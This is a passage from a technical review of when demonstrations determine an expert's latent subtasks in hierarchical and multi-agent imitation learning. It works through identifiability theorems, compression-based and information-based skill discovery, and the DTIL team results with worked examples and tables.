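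The constant latent fit in the corridor because the policy for a single latent value could move left or right at random. With Gaussian motion and small noise, the distribution of the next position from the centre would have two peaks, one on each side, and one latent value could not produce both because a single Gaussian has one peak. The theorem excludes the constant latent by assuming that no subtask contains such a choice. If an expert's real subtask is "get past the table on either side", the assumption is false, and a model of this kind would have to split the subtask in two.

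In simulations that met the assumptions, with three hidden values and between 2 and 100 observed dimensions, the learned values matched the true ones with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of at least 0.996, after allowing for renumbering. On real motion-capture recordings of salsa dancing, however, the model used one value for both the basic forward-and-backward step and turning, then switched to a second value. A dancer would probably count the turn as a separate figure. The paper also reports that current estimation methods are very sensitive to tuning and tend to leave some values unused, so a learner can miss a solution even when the data are sufficient to determine it.

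### When switching depends on the state

The 2023 theorem covers switching that does not depend on z. It does not cover an expert who changes target on reaching a landmark, because ζ(x|s,x⁻) then depends on the state. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to this case. The proof has to deal with the same exchange of labels that remained possible in the corridor, in which the numbering differs from place to place.

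At each position, the next position follows a mixture of K Gaussians. A 1968 theorem establishes that the data determine the components of such a mixture, but not their order. Two models that fit equally well therefore have the same components at each position, but value 1 of the latent variable in the first model might match value 1 in the second at one position and value 2 at the next.

Continuity prevents the matching between latent values and subtasks from changing within a small neighbourhood. Suppose "going right" has expected next position z + 1 and "going left" has z − 1, so the two are 2 apart everywhere. Within a small enough neighbourhood, neither changes by more than 0.5. If the matching changed there, one latent value's expected position would have to jump by about 2, which contradicts continuity.

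Continuity alone does not fix the labels where two rules cross. For example, the rules z and −z give the same expected position at 0. Swapping their labels on one side of 0 gives the rules |z| and −|z|, which are still continuous but not analytic, because they have a corner at 0. The 2026 theorem requires analytic rules, which excludes this swap and so extends one numbering across the whole space. No such condition applies in the corridor, because nothing connects the policy at cell 0 with the policy at cell 1.

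The same argument should work for imitation when the action is continuous and each subtask's policy is Gaussian, because the actions in any one state then also follow a mixture of K Gaussians. This argument determines π up to a single renumbering of the subtasks. Determining ζ takes a second argument, which compares histories that end in the same state but indicate different subtasks.

Say there are two subtasks. After one history, the expert was pursuing subtask 1 with probability 0.9, and after another, with probability 0.2. The probability that subtask 1 comes next is 0.75 after the first history and 0.40 after the second. Writing u for ζ(1|s,1) and v for ζ(1|s,2),

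0.9u + 0.1v = 0.75

0.2u + 0.8v = 0.40,

which gives u = 0.8 and v = 0.3. If both histories had pointed to subtask 1 equally strongly, the two equations would have been the same, and u and v would have remained unknown.

Two further assumptions ensure that such histories exist. In some region of the space, every subtask must continue with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is below one half. There must also be histories in which each movement is more than (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times as probable under the true subtask as under any other. This ratio is 1.5 when ε is 0.2. If subtasks last longer, ε can be smaller, so the movements can be less distinctive. The switching probabilities must also be analytic functions of the state.

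Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) tried the method on videos of a ball that moves in one of four diagonal directions and changes direction at the walls. With state-dependent switching, the learned values matched the true directions with an F1 score of 1.000 on the frames the model had seen and 0.932 on its predictions of later ones. Without it, the scores were 0.867 and 0.362. SNLDS, an earlier method with state-dependent switching but no identifiability proof, reached 0.998 and 0.913. This is expected because identifiability is a property of the model family, so any training method that fits well can benefit from it. The paper's real videos, of hip-hop dancing, had no reference labels to score the learned values against.

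### What different demonstrators add

Differences between demonstrators are another source of information. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, considers recordings that include observations and each demonstrator's identity but not the actions, which are the hidden variable. Schur's example is a video of a television that changes channel. If the channel changes equally often for every viewer, the television may be faulty, but if the rate varies between viewers, they are probably using a remote control.

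For an observation o and demonstrator e, the next observation o′ follows

p(o′|o,e) = Σₐ πₑ(a|o) · p(o′|o,a).

Demonstrators choose actions with different probabilities, but each action has the same effect whoever chooses it. Data from only one demonstrator do not determine the parts of a mixture of outcomes. Schur proves this by writing an even split between two outcomes both as a mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and as a mixture of (¾, ¼) and (¼, ¾). These two mixtures are the corridor models with q = 1 and q = ¾.

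More demonstrators narrow the possible explanations, but the demonstrators have to differ a great deal. Suppose one person turns right at cell 0 on 90% of visits and another on 20%. This could be explained by two goals, one that always produces a right turn and one that always produces a left turn, or by two latent values that produce right turns 90% and 20% of the time. Schur's method selects the explanation whose latent values have the least spread-out effects, measured by det(TᵀT), where each column of T holds the probabilities of right and left under one latent value. This determinant is 1 for the goals and 0.49 for the alternative, so the method would select the alternative, and the latent would represent the person instead of the goal.

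Schur excludes such cases by requiring the demonstrators' policies to be "sufficiently scattered". If the latent variable has two values, this means that one demonstrator always chooses the first and another always chooses the second. If it has more, the requirement implies that each value has some demonstrators who never choose it. The policies must be sufficiently scattered at every observation for the theorem to apply.

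When the condition holds, the data determine the hidden actions at each observation except for their numbering, which could still differ between observations. Schur then shows that the numbering is the same everywhere if the space of observations is connected, each action's effects change continuously across it, and no two actions have the same effect at any observation. The last requirement replaces the analytic condition. A small number of labelled actions is then enough to determine the numbering for the whole space.

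Part of Schur's argument carries over to subtasks. Let the hidden variable be the subtask x, and let the recorded action replace the next observation. In a given state, demonstrator e's actions then follow a mixture of the policies π(a|s,x), weighted by how often e pursues each subtask there. The argument would determine π up to one numbering of the subtasks if people differ in which subtasks they pursue but not in how they carry them out. The learner would still need the comparison of histories to determine ζ, because Schur's demonstrators choose each action from the current observation alone, whereas a subtask depends on the one before it.

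Different histories can also serve the same purpose as different demonstrators. On the second visit to cell 0, an expert always goes the same way as before, whether left or right. Behavior after these two histories differs as much as that of two demonstrators who each pursue a single goal, which is why the second walk determined the policy at cell 0 when the first could not.

### Do real demonstrations meet the assumptions?

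Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the assumptions are fundamentally difficult to check on real data, where the hidden values are unknown. Some assumptions are still more plausible than others.

| Assumption | Needed for | In real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The current state and previous subtask are enough to predict the next subtask | State-dependent switching | Doubtful. People remember what they have already done, and the recorded state may not show it. |
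| Switching takes no account of the state | The 2023 result on fixed switching probabilities | Rarely true. People usually change subtask because they have reached or finished something. |
| Each subtask gives one Gaussian movement in each state | Both switching theorems | Plausible for a smooth reach by one route. False for button presses, moves on a grid, or a subtask with two routes. |
| Movements are analytic functions of the state | Both switching theorems | Roughly true in free space. False at contact, for example when a gripper meets an object. |
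| Any two subtasks differ in movement somewhere | Both switching theorems | Usually true. False for subtasks that differ only in purpose, such as fetching a cup to wash it or to fill it. |
| Every subtask can begin or continue in almost every state | State-dependent switching | Often false. Nobody boards a plane from the kitchen. |
| In some region, each subtask continues with a probability above one half | State-dependent switching | Plausible, since most subtasks last for many recorded steps. |
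| Some histories clearly reveal each subtask | State-dependent switching | Plausible if the routes separate early. Doubtful if the movements start alike. |
| Switching probabilities are analytic | Recovering ζ | Doubtful when a person switches at the moment of touching something, though a steep smooth curve may come close. |
| The data record who gave each demonstration | Demonstrator diversity | Easy to arrange. |
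| Everyone carries out a given subtask in the same way | Demonstrator diversity | Doubtful. People differ in speed, grip and route. |
| In every state, each subtask has demonstrators who never pursue it there | Demonstrator diversity | Rarely true, unless someone assigns the subtasks. |
| In every state, the subtasks' action distributions are distinct, and none is a weighted combination of the others | Demonstrator diversity | False wherever two targets lie in the same direction. |
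| The space of states is connected, and policies vary continuously across it | Demonstrator diversity | False if the state includes an on-off fact, such as whether the hand is holding a box. |

If the demonstrators are too alike in a few states, Schur's result still holds in the remaining states, provided that those are connected. If they are split into separate regions, each region has its own numbering of the latent values. For example, a binary variable such as "holding a box" can split the states in two, so value 1 could mean "go to the shelf" when the hand is empty and "go to the door" when it is full.

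Satisfying one assumption can violate another. The landmark task violates the assumption in the first row because the recorded state omits which landmarks the agent has visited. Adding three yes-or-no entries would supply that information but also divide the state space into eight pieces with no continuous path between them. By Schur's argument, the numbering could then differ from piece to piece, so the learner would need some labelled steps from each one.

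## Partitions that fit the demonstrations but are not the expert's subtasks

When demonstrations do not meet the conditions for a unique grouping of steps, several groupings can fit them equally well, and the one learned depends on the learner's design. Some designs favour short descriptions, while others favour few switches between skills or dissimilar skills. The learner recovers the expert's subtasks only if those subtasks also have the property its design favours.

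One experiment in *Discovering hierarchies using Imitation Learning from hierarchy aware policies* used a grid-world expert with hand-written options. The experimenters ran DDO (Deep Discovery of Options), a soft-EM method, on recordings of the expert's movements. DDO imitated this expert better than it had imitated experts without options; its error in valuing states was 0.014, compared with at least 0.198 for the others. But the options it inferred did not look much like the hand-written ones. The comparison was only visual, but poor imitation cannot explain the mismatch.

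### Two extremes that fit perfectly

Most of these methods choose the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2022) calls this objective underspecified and describes two degenerate solutions that satisfy it. One uses a single skill (a latent value and its low-level policy) for each entire trajectory, and the other uses a new skill at every time step.

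In the landmark task, a whole-trajectory skill would mean "repeat demonstration 17", and the low-level policy would reproduce that entire tour. A one-step skill would mean "left" or "up", so it would already specify the low-level policy's action. Both solutions reproduce the recorded actions without a latent value for "go to red".

Many learners easily end up with one-step skills because of how they infer the latent. An encoder network reads the whole recording, including the actions, and assigns the latent values. A decoder network then predicts each action from the state and the latent. If the latent can change at every step, the encoder can use it to pass each action to the decoder. DDO has no such encoder but came close to the same result in a grid of four rooms, where four of its six options had an average stopping probability between 0.64 and 0.81 per step.

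### Charging for each skill

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, LOVE (Learning Options Via comprEssion), searches for the shortest description of the demonstrations. It extends VTA (Variational Temporal Abstraction), a model in which a binary variable at each step determines whether a new skill begins. Each skill has its own policy and stopping rule. Someone who knew these could reconstruct a demonstration from the ordered list of skills, so the description only has to include a skill when it starts.

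An efficient code spends −log p(x) on naming skill x, where p(x) is that skill's share of all skill starts, so common skills have short names. The average cost of a demonstration, its code length, is then

L_CL = n_s · H, with H = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x).

Here n_s is the average number of skills per demonstration and H is the entropy of skill use, which is low when a few skills are used most of the time. With natural logarithms, H is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

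On its own, this cost would favour one skill that never changes, whether or not it reproduced the actions. LOVE therefore solves a constrained problem:

minimize L_CL subject to L_fit ≤ C.

L_fit is the negative of a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so a small value means a good fit. In practice, the program adds λ·L_CL to the training loss and adjusts λ after every update. In the grid-world experiments, λ rises slightly when L_fit is at most 0.05 and falls slightly when L_fit is higher. The weight on compression therefore increases only while the model reproduces the demonstrations well.

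One-step skills score badly on code length, but Jiang and colleagues found that training could still get stuck in them. So during training they block boundaries that would make a skill shorter than three steps, and they remove the block when they use the skills.

Simple Colors, a small dataset, shows what the code length can distinguish. Each sequence has six blocks of three identical frames, and each block is yellow (probability 0.4), blue (0.4) or green (0.2).

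| Grouping | Skills per sequence | Entropy of skill use | Code length (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per frame | 18 | 1.05 | 19.0 |
| One skill per block | 6 | 1.05 | 6.3 |
| One skill per sequence | 1 | 6.33 | 6.3 |

One-frame skills give a code three times as long as blocks do, but whole-sequence skills give a code of the same length as blocks. Whole-sequence skills are excluded because there are 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences and the model had only 10 skills. A full description length would also count the bits needed to store the skills themselves, which Jiang and colleagues leave to future work.

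### How well compression recovered the boundaries

On Simple Colors, LOVE and VTA fitted the data about equally well, with losses of 2,838 and 2,868. LOVE's average code length was 6.34 nats, close to the optimum, and VTA's was 7.58. LOVE found the true boundaries with an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for VTA, whose results also varied much more between runs. LOVE occasionally went below the optimal code length by reproducing the frames imperfectly, so the constraint on fit matters.

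The harder test used a ten-by-ten grid with walls and six objects, drawn from ten types. A search program generated 2,000 demonstrations in which an agent picked up three objects in a specified order, but the learners did not see these instructions. Jiang and colleagues then compared the learned boundaries with the moments when the agent finished one pickup and set off for the next. Precision is the share of learned boundaries that were real, and recall is the share of real boundaries the learner found.

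| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| DDO, skills of at least three steps | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| VTA, skills of at least three steps | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

DDO and VTA put a boundary at almost every step, which explains their near-perfect recall. The three-step minimum stopped this, but the boundaries still fell in the wrong places. All five versions reproduced the demonstrations well. The experimenters ran each version from three random starts and kept the run that scored best on that version's objective, so restarts alone did not solve the problem.

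This is good evidence for compression, because LOVE found the intended boundaries without being given subtask labels or the number of segments in each demonstration. Its skills also helped with new tasks. When an agent had to collect five objects and received a reward only at the end, only LOVE achieved high returns. With a reward for each object, DDO with the three-step minimum also succeeded, but it needed more than eight times as much practice as LOVE.

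On new tasks with three objects, however, that version of DDO did about as well as LOVE. Its skills moved toward objects and then stopped at seemingly random places, which was apparently enough to help the agent explore. A skill can therefore be useful even if it doesn't start and end where the expert's subtasks do.

Compression works well when the expert reuses a small set of subtasks in varying orders. In the double walk along the corridor, it would correctly select the goal latent, which needs one skill per demonstration, over the exchanged latent, which needs four. It fails when subtasks always occur together. Suppose a cook always washes a vegetable before chopping it and always cracks an egg before whisking it, and each demonstration contains two of these pairs, chosen at random. Each demonstration takes 4 × ln 4 = 5.5 nats to encode with four separate subtasks, but only 2 × ln 2 =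 1.4 nats with two merged skills, "wash and chop" and "crack and whisk". If the state shows whether the vegetable is clean, a single policy can carry out both halves, so the merged skills fit just as well and LOVE would select them.

### Expecting segments of a certain length

*CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2019) had already addressed both degenerate solutions with an assumption about segment length. Its model predicts where the first segment of a demonstration ends, summarizes that segment in a latent value, masks it out, and repeats the process on the rest. A decoder reproduces the actions in each segment from the states and that segment's latent value. During training, a step can belong partly to two segments, so the model can adjust the boundaries gradually.

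The model's prior gives a segment of n steps a probability proportional to λⁿ/n!, where λ is roughly the expected length. With λ = 3, a three-step segment is about 277 times as probable as a ten-step one. This prior discourages one-step segments when λ is large, and whole-trajectory segments when λ is much shorter than the trajectory. It would suit an expert whose subtasks all take about the same time. For a warehouse worker who crosses the building and then scans a barcode, it would favour splitting the walk into pieces or combining it with the scan.

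The designer must also choose M, the maximum number of segments in a demonstration. M need not be exact, because some segments may be empty, but Kipf and colleagues note that supplying the correct number is a form of weak supervision. Jiang and colleagues object that this number is hard to know before anyone has decided what the skills are.

### Latents that an observer can predict

*Directed-Info GAIL* relies on directed information, the score that Chen and colleagues used to discourage collapse to one latent value. Its formula is

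I = H(x₀…x_h) − Σₜ H(xₜ | x₀…xₜ₋₁, s₀,a₀,…,sₜ).

The first term is the entropy of the latent sequence, and the sum is an observer's remaining uncertainty. Because the score rewards changes that follow visible events, it would suit an expert who starts unloading whenever a lorry arrives and goes back to sorting parcels when it is empty.

Directed information would be a misleading score when the expert chooses a subtask before their actions reveal the choice. Suppose a person sets off for the kitchen or the bedroom with equal probability, walks down a shared hall, and turns left or right at the end. The true latent takes one of two values at the first step and keeps it, so its entropy is ln 2 = 0.69. An observer cannot predict the first value, so the remaining uncertainty is also 0.69 and the directed information is zero. Another latent has one value for the hall, a second for the kitchen side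 and a third for the bedroom side. Its entropy is also 0.69, but the person's position reveals each new value, so its directed information is 0.69. A policy can reproduce the walks with either latent, since with the second it can turn left or right at random at the end of the hall. The latent that records the person's location therefore scores higher than the one that records their destination.

In *Directed-Info GAIL*, the partition depends mainly on pretraining, because the algorithm does not use this score to choose it. The algorithm first trains an encoder and a decoder on the demonstrations. It then freezes the encoder, which assigns the latent values, so the information term can only change the policy. The algorithm also drops the first term of the formula, and the remainder reaches its maximum, zero, for any fully predictable latent, including one that never changes.

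Circle-World, one of the paper's test tasks, shows how much that pretraining matters. An agent draws a circle clockwise and then retraces it anticlockwise, so each position appears with two opposite movements. A latent with two values has to distinguish the two passes at every position, but it can do so in more than one way. One value can mean "clockwise" and the other "anticlockwise". Or one value can cover movement from left to right, which occurs on the upper half of the clockwise pass and the lower half of the anticlockwise pass, and the other can cover movement from right to left.

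The pretrained model split the drawings into semicircles. When the experimenters added a penalty on the number of times the latent changed value, the model split them into clockwise and anticlockwise passes instead. If the drawing starts at the leftmost point, splitting by direction of rotation takes one switch and splitting into semicircles takes three. The penalty produced the intended split, but an expert who thought in terms of "draw to the right" and "draw to the left" could have made exactly the same recordings, and the penalty would then have replaced that expert's actual subtasks with a split the expert never used.

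The method also divided demonstrations of a robot arm into picking up an object and placing it, apparently as intended, judging by the images and videos. Despite this sensible division, the learned policy at first failed at the task because the arm reached the object but didn't grasp it. The policy improved only after the experimenters added a direct penalty for differences from the expert's actions.

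### The fewest subtasks that separate conflicting actions

Qiu and colleagues regard a subgoal as a selection variable, meaning that the demonstrations contain only the states and actions that lead to the chosen subgoal. They define subtasks as the smallest set of options that meets two conditions:

- Some option generates each stretch of the demonstrations.
- If two stretches call for different action probabilities in the same state, they belong to different options.

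In the landmark task, heading from the centre to red, green and blue would therefore require three options. The definition suits experts whose subtasks require different actions in at least one state. But someone who walks to a door and then unlocks it never needs two different actions in the same state, so one option is enough, and the definition merges two subtasks that most people would separate. It also doesn't distinguish the goal latent from the exchanged latent in the corridor, since both use two options.

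Their algorithm approximates this definition by searching for repeated patterns. It arranges the states and actions in a matrix X, with one column per time step, and writes X approximately as a sum of patterns placed at different times. Each pattern is a candidate subtask, and a second matrix, H, marks where each pattern starts. One penalty pushes the entries of H toward 0 or 1, another keeps the number of starts small, and a third discourages using two patterns to explain the same stretch of data.

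On a version of the coloured blocks, the algorithm found boundaries with an F1 score of 0.99, compared with the 0.91 that Jiang and colleagues reported for LOVE. The comparison favours Qiu and colleagues' method because their data contained one number per frame instead of an image, and the algorithm was given the correct number and length of the patterns.

The designer's settings probably influenced the driving experiment as well. Cars followed one of two paths that crossed twice, and the algorithm plausibly divided each drive into three parts at the crossings. However, each drive lasted about 110 steps and patterns could be at most 40 steps long, so the algorithm needed at least three patterns to cover a drive. It could not have returned "follow the yellow path" as one subtask, although the driver had been given that task.

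In a simulated kitchen, the learned subtasks helped an agent perform familiar actions in new combinations, and the agent earned higher returns than with Directed-Info GAIL or Option-GAIL. This is evidence that the learned subtasks can be reused, but not that they match the kitchen's subtasks.

### Distinct skills and the number of latent values

*SkillPlug* adds a set of learned skills to a robot's policy and a router that mixes them for each short run of actions. One term in its training loss penalizes skills that have similar effects on the policy's internal features in the same scene. This would suit an expert with a few clearly different movements, but it would discourage separate skills for opening the top drawer and the one below it, because the movements are nearly the same even though the purposes differ.

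Adding the penalty raised average success on seven simulated tasks from 68.6% to 83.7%, and success on new tasks with few demonstrations from 36.0% to 41.0%. These figures come from single training runs and measure performance, not agreement with subtasks. The skills were movements such as "open the gripper" and "move right". While the robot approached a kiwi fruit, the router used both at once, so no single skill corresponded to "fetch the kiwi".

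The effect of such penalties also depends on K. In *SkillPlug*, the success rate was 76% with two skills, 88% with four and 90% with six. The skills became more alike as K grew, and with four skills, two were already active at nearly the same times. Choosing K by success rate alone would therefore give six skills, some of them close variants of one another.

Choosing too few latent values harms grounding more than choosing too many. With two values for three landmarks, at least one value has to cover parts of two subtasks, and renumbering the values cannot separate them. With six values, "go to red" might split into "go to red from the left" and "go to red from the right", but a person with some labelled steps could assign both values to the same subtask. This doesn't work if a value covers some steps from "go to red" and some from "go to green", which can happen even with many values.

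Some methods leave surplus latent values unused. LOVE's objective discourages using them, because splitting one of three equally common skills in half raises the entropy from 1.10 to 1.33 nats without improving the fit. On the simulated hopping robot, *Directed-Info GAIL* found similar movements with four and eight values, though the assignments were not identical. These results suggest that setting K higher than necessary is often safe, but K does not measure how many subtasks the expert had.

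### Location instead of purpose

A method can place the boundaries correctly and still assign the wrong latent values to the segments. LOVE's boundary score of 0.92 shows that it detected when the agent moved on to another object, but the score does not measure whether its latent values distinguished one object from another. Jiang and colleagues counted which objects each skill picked up and found that it picked up every type about equally often. The skills differed in where the objects were. One, for example, mostly fetched objects above the agent.

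Compression may explain why LOVE's skills did not match object types. If all ten types are equally common, naming the type takes ln 10 = 2.30 nats per pickup. Only six objects are on the grid, so identifying one by position takes at most ln 6 = 1.79 nats. LOVE also discarded three rarely used skills, which left seven, too few for each type to have its own. Someone who read "skill 1" as "fetch the diamond" would be wrong most of the time, even though each skill began and ended where a real subtask did.

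*Directed-Info GAIL* produced a similar result in a grid of four rooms, where an expert walked to an apple in one of them. One latent value covered walking from the top-left room to the bottom-right and from the top-right to the bottom-left, and another covered the reverse journeys. The values therefore distinguished travelling down the map from travelling up it, but did not identify the expert's destination, the room with the apple. For a swinging pendulum, the values marked regions such as "moving fast" and "nearly upright and slow". Both are reasonable ways to organize movement, and for the pendulum there may be no better candidate for a subtask.

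### Subgoals inside a sequence model

Researchers have more recently looked for subtasks inside a network that has already learned to predict behaviour. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) recorded simulated agents visiting coloured locations in a required order. Some agents moved through a grid world, and others were four-legged robots. The recordings contained observations and actions but no subgoals or rewards. The team trained networks to predict the next action and, as a secondary target, the next observation.

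They then trained simple classifiers to read the current subgoal from the grid-world network's internal activations. The classifiers assigned higher probability to the correct subgoal as the agent completed more of its route. The researchers also trained a controller for each subgoal, which makes a small adjustment to the activations. Switching the controllers on in the right order made the agents complete longer tasks with subgoals in new orders. Both experiments used the true subgoal labels. The results show that the activations contained information about the subgoals and could be adjusted to steer the agent, but not that a latent variable learned without labels would correspond to the same subgoals.

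For the unlabelled case, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the network and added a metacontroller, a second network that generates the controllers. During training, the metacontroller takes the whole recording as input, and a gate with a value between 0 and 1 determines when to replace the current controller. The metacontroller learned to keep a controller for a varying number of steps before switching. They report that each controller leads the agent to one meaningful elementary goal, which in these tasks means one subgoal. If so, the learned switches at least approximately match the true subgoal changes, even though training used no labels.

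This is the most encouraging of these results, since the metacontroller had to discover both the goals and the timing. The controllers also let agents learn tasks with rare rewards on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed, and they outperformed CompILE. That success is weaker evidence about the exact timing, because DDO had worked well on three-object tasks despite its badly placed boundaries. Agreement with the reference subgoals also depends on how they are defined. A subgoal was one coloured location for the four-legged robot but two consecutive ones in the grid world. A learner that switched at every location would match the reference subgoals on the robot but split each of them in half in the grid world.

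## Separate labels for each member of a team

Members of a team can pursue different subtasks at the same time, so a team demonstration contains a separate hidden sequence of subtasks for each member. The natural approach is to learn a separate two-level model for each member. However, even if each model's latent divides that member's steps perfectly, value 2 may stand for different subtasks in different models.

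### One numbering per member

Suppose two workers serve three conveyor belts, A, B and C, and each worker's latent has three values, one per belt. There are 3! = 6 ways to number one worker's values and 6 × 6 = 36 ways to number both workers' values. Only 6 of the 36 give every belt the same number for both workers. In general, a team of n members with K subtasks has (K!)ⁿ numberings, of which K! are consistent across members. For five members and three subtasks, 6 of the 7,776 numberings are consistent.

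The demonstrations can't show which numberings are consistent. Write o for what a member observes, which may be less than the full state. The probability of a team demonstration is then

P = E · ∏ᵢ [ Σ ∏ₜ ζᵢ(xₜ|oₜ,xₜ₋₁) · πᵢ(aₜ|oₜ,xₜ) ],

where E belongs to the environment, and bracket i contains only member i's observations, actions and latent values. Each bracket sums over one member's possible latent sequences. Renumbering the second member's values reorders the terms in that member's sum and changes nothing else. The members do influence each other, but only through what they observe, because neither policy takes the other member's latent as an input.

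Separate labels can cause errors when a program compares two members' values to check whether they are doing the same job. Suppose the first worker's values 1, 2 and 3 stand for belts A, B and C, while the second worker's stand for A, C and B. When both workers go to B, their values are 2 and 3, so the program reports different jobs. When the first goes to B and the second to C, both values are 2, so the program reports the same job.

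| Second worker's numbering compared with the first's | Cases out of 36 | Same belt, reported as same | Different belts, reported as same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 6 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Two values swapped | 18 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| All three values moved | 12 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 6 |

Averaged over the 36 numberings, the program reports a match for one third of the pairs whether or not the workers are at the same belt. The comparison therefore can't show whether two workers are at the same belt if the numbering is unknown.

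Renumbering the labels does no harm here if the same change applies to both members. If belt B is labeled "3" in both models, the comparison still works, even though nobody knows which belt 3 is. Consistency between members is a weaker requirement than grounding, and events in the task can sometimes supply it. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) describes two tasks that differ in this respect. In Movers, lifting a box takes two people, so every joint pick-up shows that both members were after the same box, and their latent values at that moment should have the same number. In Cleanup, one person can carry a bag and good teammates choose different bags, so pairing the values that most often occur together would give two different bags the same number.

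### How DTIL learns a team

DTIL (Deep Team Imitation Learner), a 2025 algorithm by Seo and Unhelkar, extends IDIL to teams whose members can't observe everything. Its motivating task, Multi-Jobs, is a version of the conveyor-belt example on a ten-by-ten floor. Each worker observes six numbers: two for its own position, one for whether it is doing a job, one for whether the teammate is in view, and two for the teammate's relative position. The teammate is in view only within a distance of 2, and otherwise the last three numbers are zero. A worker has to reach a belt to find out whether any jobs are left there. If both workers go to the same belt, they distract each other and neither completes a job, so coordination in this task mostly means going to different belts.

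DTIL gives each member i its own πᵢ(a|o,x) and ζᵢ(x|o,x⁻) and minimises

Σᵢ [ D(ρᵢ(o,a,x) ‖ ρ_E(o,a,x)) + D(ρᵢ(o,x,x⁻) ‖ ρ_E(o,x,x⁻)) ],

where D is an f-divergence and ρ_E is the occupancy of the corresponding expert. As in IDIL, the first term updates π and the second updates ζ, both through IQ-Learn. While one member learns, its teammates count as part of the environment. No term contains two members' latents, so renumbering one member's values, along with the labels DTIL infers for that member, leaves the sum unchanged.

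Seo and Unhelkar prove that, for given teammates, only one pair of policies produces a given ρᵢ(o,a,x,x⁻). This is the team version of the uniqueness theorem for a single demonstrator, and applying either theorem requires the expert's x.

The E-step runs a separate Viterbi search for each member. With two members, four latent values and 100 steps, this takes about 3,200 comparisons. BTIL, the algorithm in the 2022 paper, originally processed all combinations of the members' values together, which would take about 25,600. The separate search loses no information about consistency, because the joint probability splits into one factor per member. When some demonstrations have labels, DTIL uses them and infers the rest.

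As with IDIL, a theorem guarantees that the loss never rises, under the same conditions and with the same mismatch between proof and algorithm. Seo and Unhelkar argue that because the loss cannot fall below zero, it must converge to a local optimum. Their argument shows only that the loss converges to some value, which may not be a local optimum. They also note that without labels or rules for the subtasks, several solutions can reproduce the same demonstrations.

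### Three belts without labels

The experiments on Multi-Jobs-3, the version with three belts, used 50 training demonstrations from scripted workers. A scripted worker heads for its chosen belt, with some random noise, and waits nearby if its teammate is already there. It picks a new belt at random when it finds no jobs. Whenever it meets its teammate, it chooses again and may pick the same belt. The learner was given the number of subtasks (three) but no labels.

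Seo and Unhelkar then plotted the paths that the learned policies took under each latent value. Each value led to a different conveyor belt, but values 2 and 3 were swapped relative to the expert's numbering. MA-OptionGAIL, a baseline that trains Option-GAIL separately for each member, produced paths that differed less clearly between values.

This result is encouraging because DTIL apparently recovered the right groups and got only their numbers wrong. But the test was close to a best case, since the belts are far apart, each subtask is just a destination, and the number of latent values was correct. Seo and Unhelkar warn that an unsupervised learner may develop action policies that match none of the expert's subtasks.

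The swap would be harmless if it occurred in both workers' models. If it occurred in only one, the pair would match the middle row of the table above, and a monitor comparing raw values would miss two of the three possible collisions and report two that weren't happening.

The paper gives no score for this experiment because, in its words, "no clear metric exists" for the quality of subtask-driven behaviour. That may be true of behaviour, but the labels could have been scored. The workers were scripted, so their real subtasks were known, and a matching algorithm could have paired the learned values with them. Using one pairing for the whole team would show whether two members' models numbered the subtasks differently, whereas pairing each member's values separately would give both models a perfect score despite the conflict.

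### Labels for a fifth of the demonstrations

Because 20% of the training data had subtask labels, the models' latent values did not have to be matched to subtasks after training. Seo and Unhelkar measured how often each model inferred the expert's actual subtask. They used four tasks: Multi-Jobs with two belts, Multi-Jobs with three belts, Movers, and Flood, in which a police car and a fire truck rescue people from four sites. Scripted experts again supplied 50 demonstrations for training and another 100 for testing.

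| Team member | Chance | MA-OptionGAIL | DTIL | BTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Jobs-2, first | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.75 | – |
| Multi-Jobs-2, second | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | – |
| Multi-Jobs-3, first | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.78 | – |
| Multi-Jobs-3, second | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.72 | – |
| Movers, first | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Movers, second | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Flood, first | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
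| Flood, second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

DTIL's accuracy was well above chance for every member, ranging from 0.57 to 0.78. These results are good evidence that a modest number of labels can ground each model. MA-OptionGAIL had the same share of labels but was much less accurate, falling to chance for one member in Flood, so labels alone don't guarantee high accuracy.

DTIL's labels are less reliable for questions about the team. If the two members' errors are independent, DTIL has both subtasks right 61% of the time in Movers (0.78 × 0.78) and 35% of the time in Flood. In Multi-Jobs-2, comparing the inferred values gives the right answer about whether the workers are going to the same belt when both values are right or both are wrong. Under the same assumption, that happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, not far above the 50% from guessing. Errors may well be correlated, for instance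 when the workers meet and both reconsider, so it would be better to measure agreement on pairs directly than to multiply individual accuracies.

Plots of the labelled models agreed with the accuracies. When the subtask was fixed in Multi-Jobs-3, DTIL's paths closely resembled the expert's, while MA-OptionGAIL's were noisy and did not settle on one belt. The experimenters also started both workers on paths that crossed in the middle of the floor, so that each would observe the other and perhaps change its plan. Over five runs, the outcomes varied for both the scripted team and DTIL but were nearly the same for MA-OptionGAIL.

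### Good labels with a useless policy

In Movers, the most accurate labels came with one of the worst policies.

| Method | Subtask accuracy, two members | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | – | −99 |
| BTIL, some labels | 0.90, 0.91 | −150 |
| MA-OptionGAIL, some labels | 0.35, 0.46 | −150 |
| DTIL, some labels | 0.78, 0.78 | −99 |
| DTIL, no labels | – | −108 |
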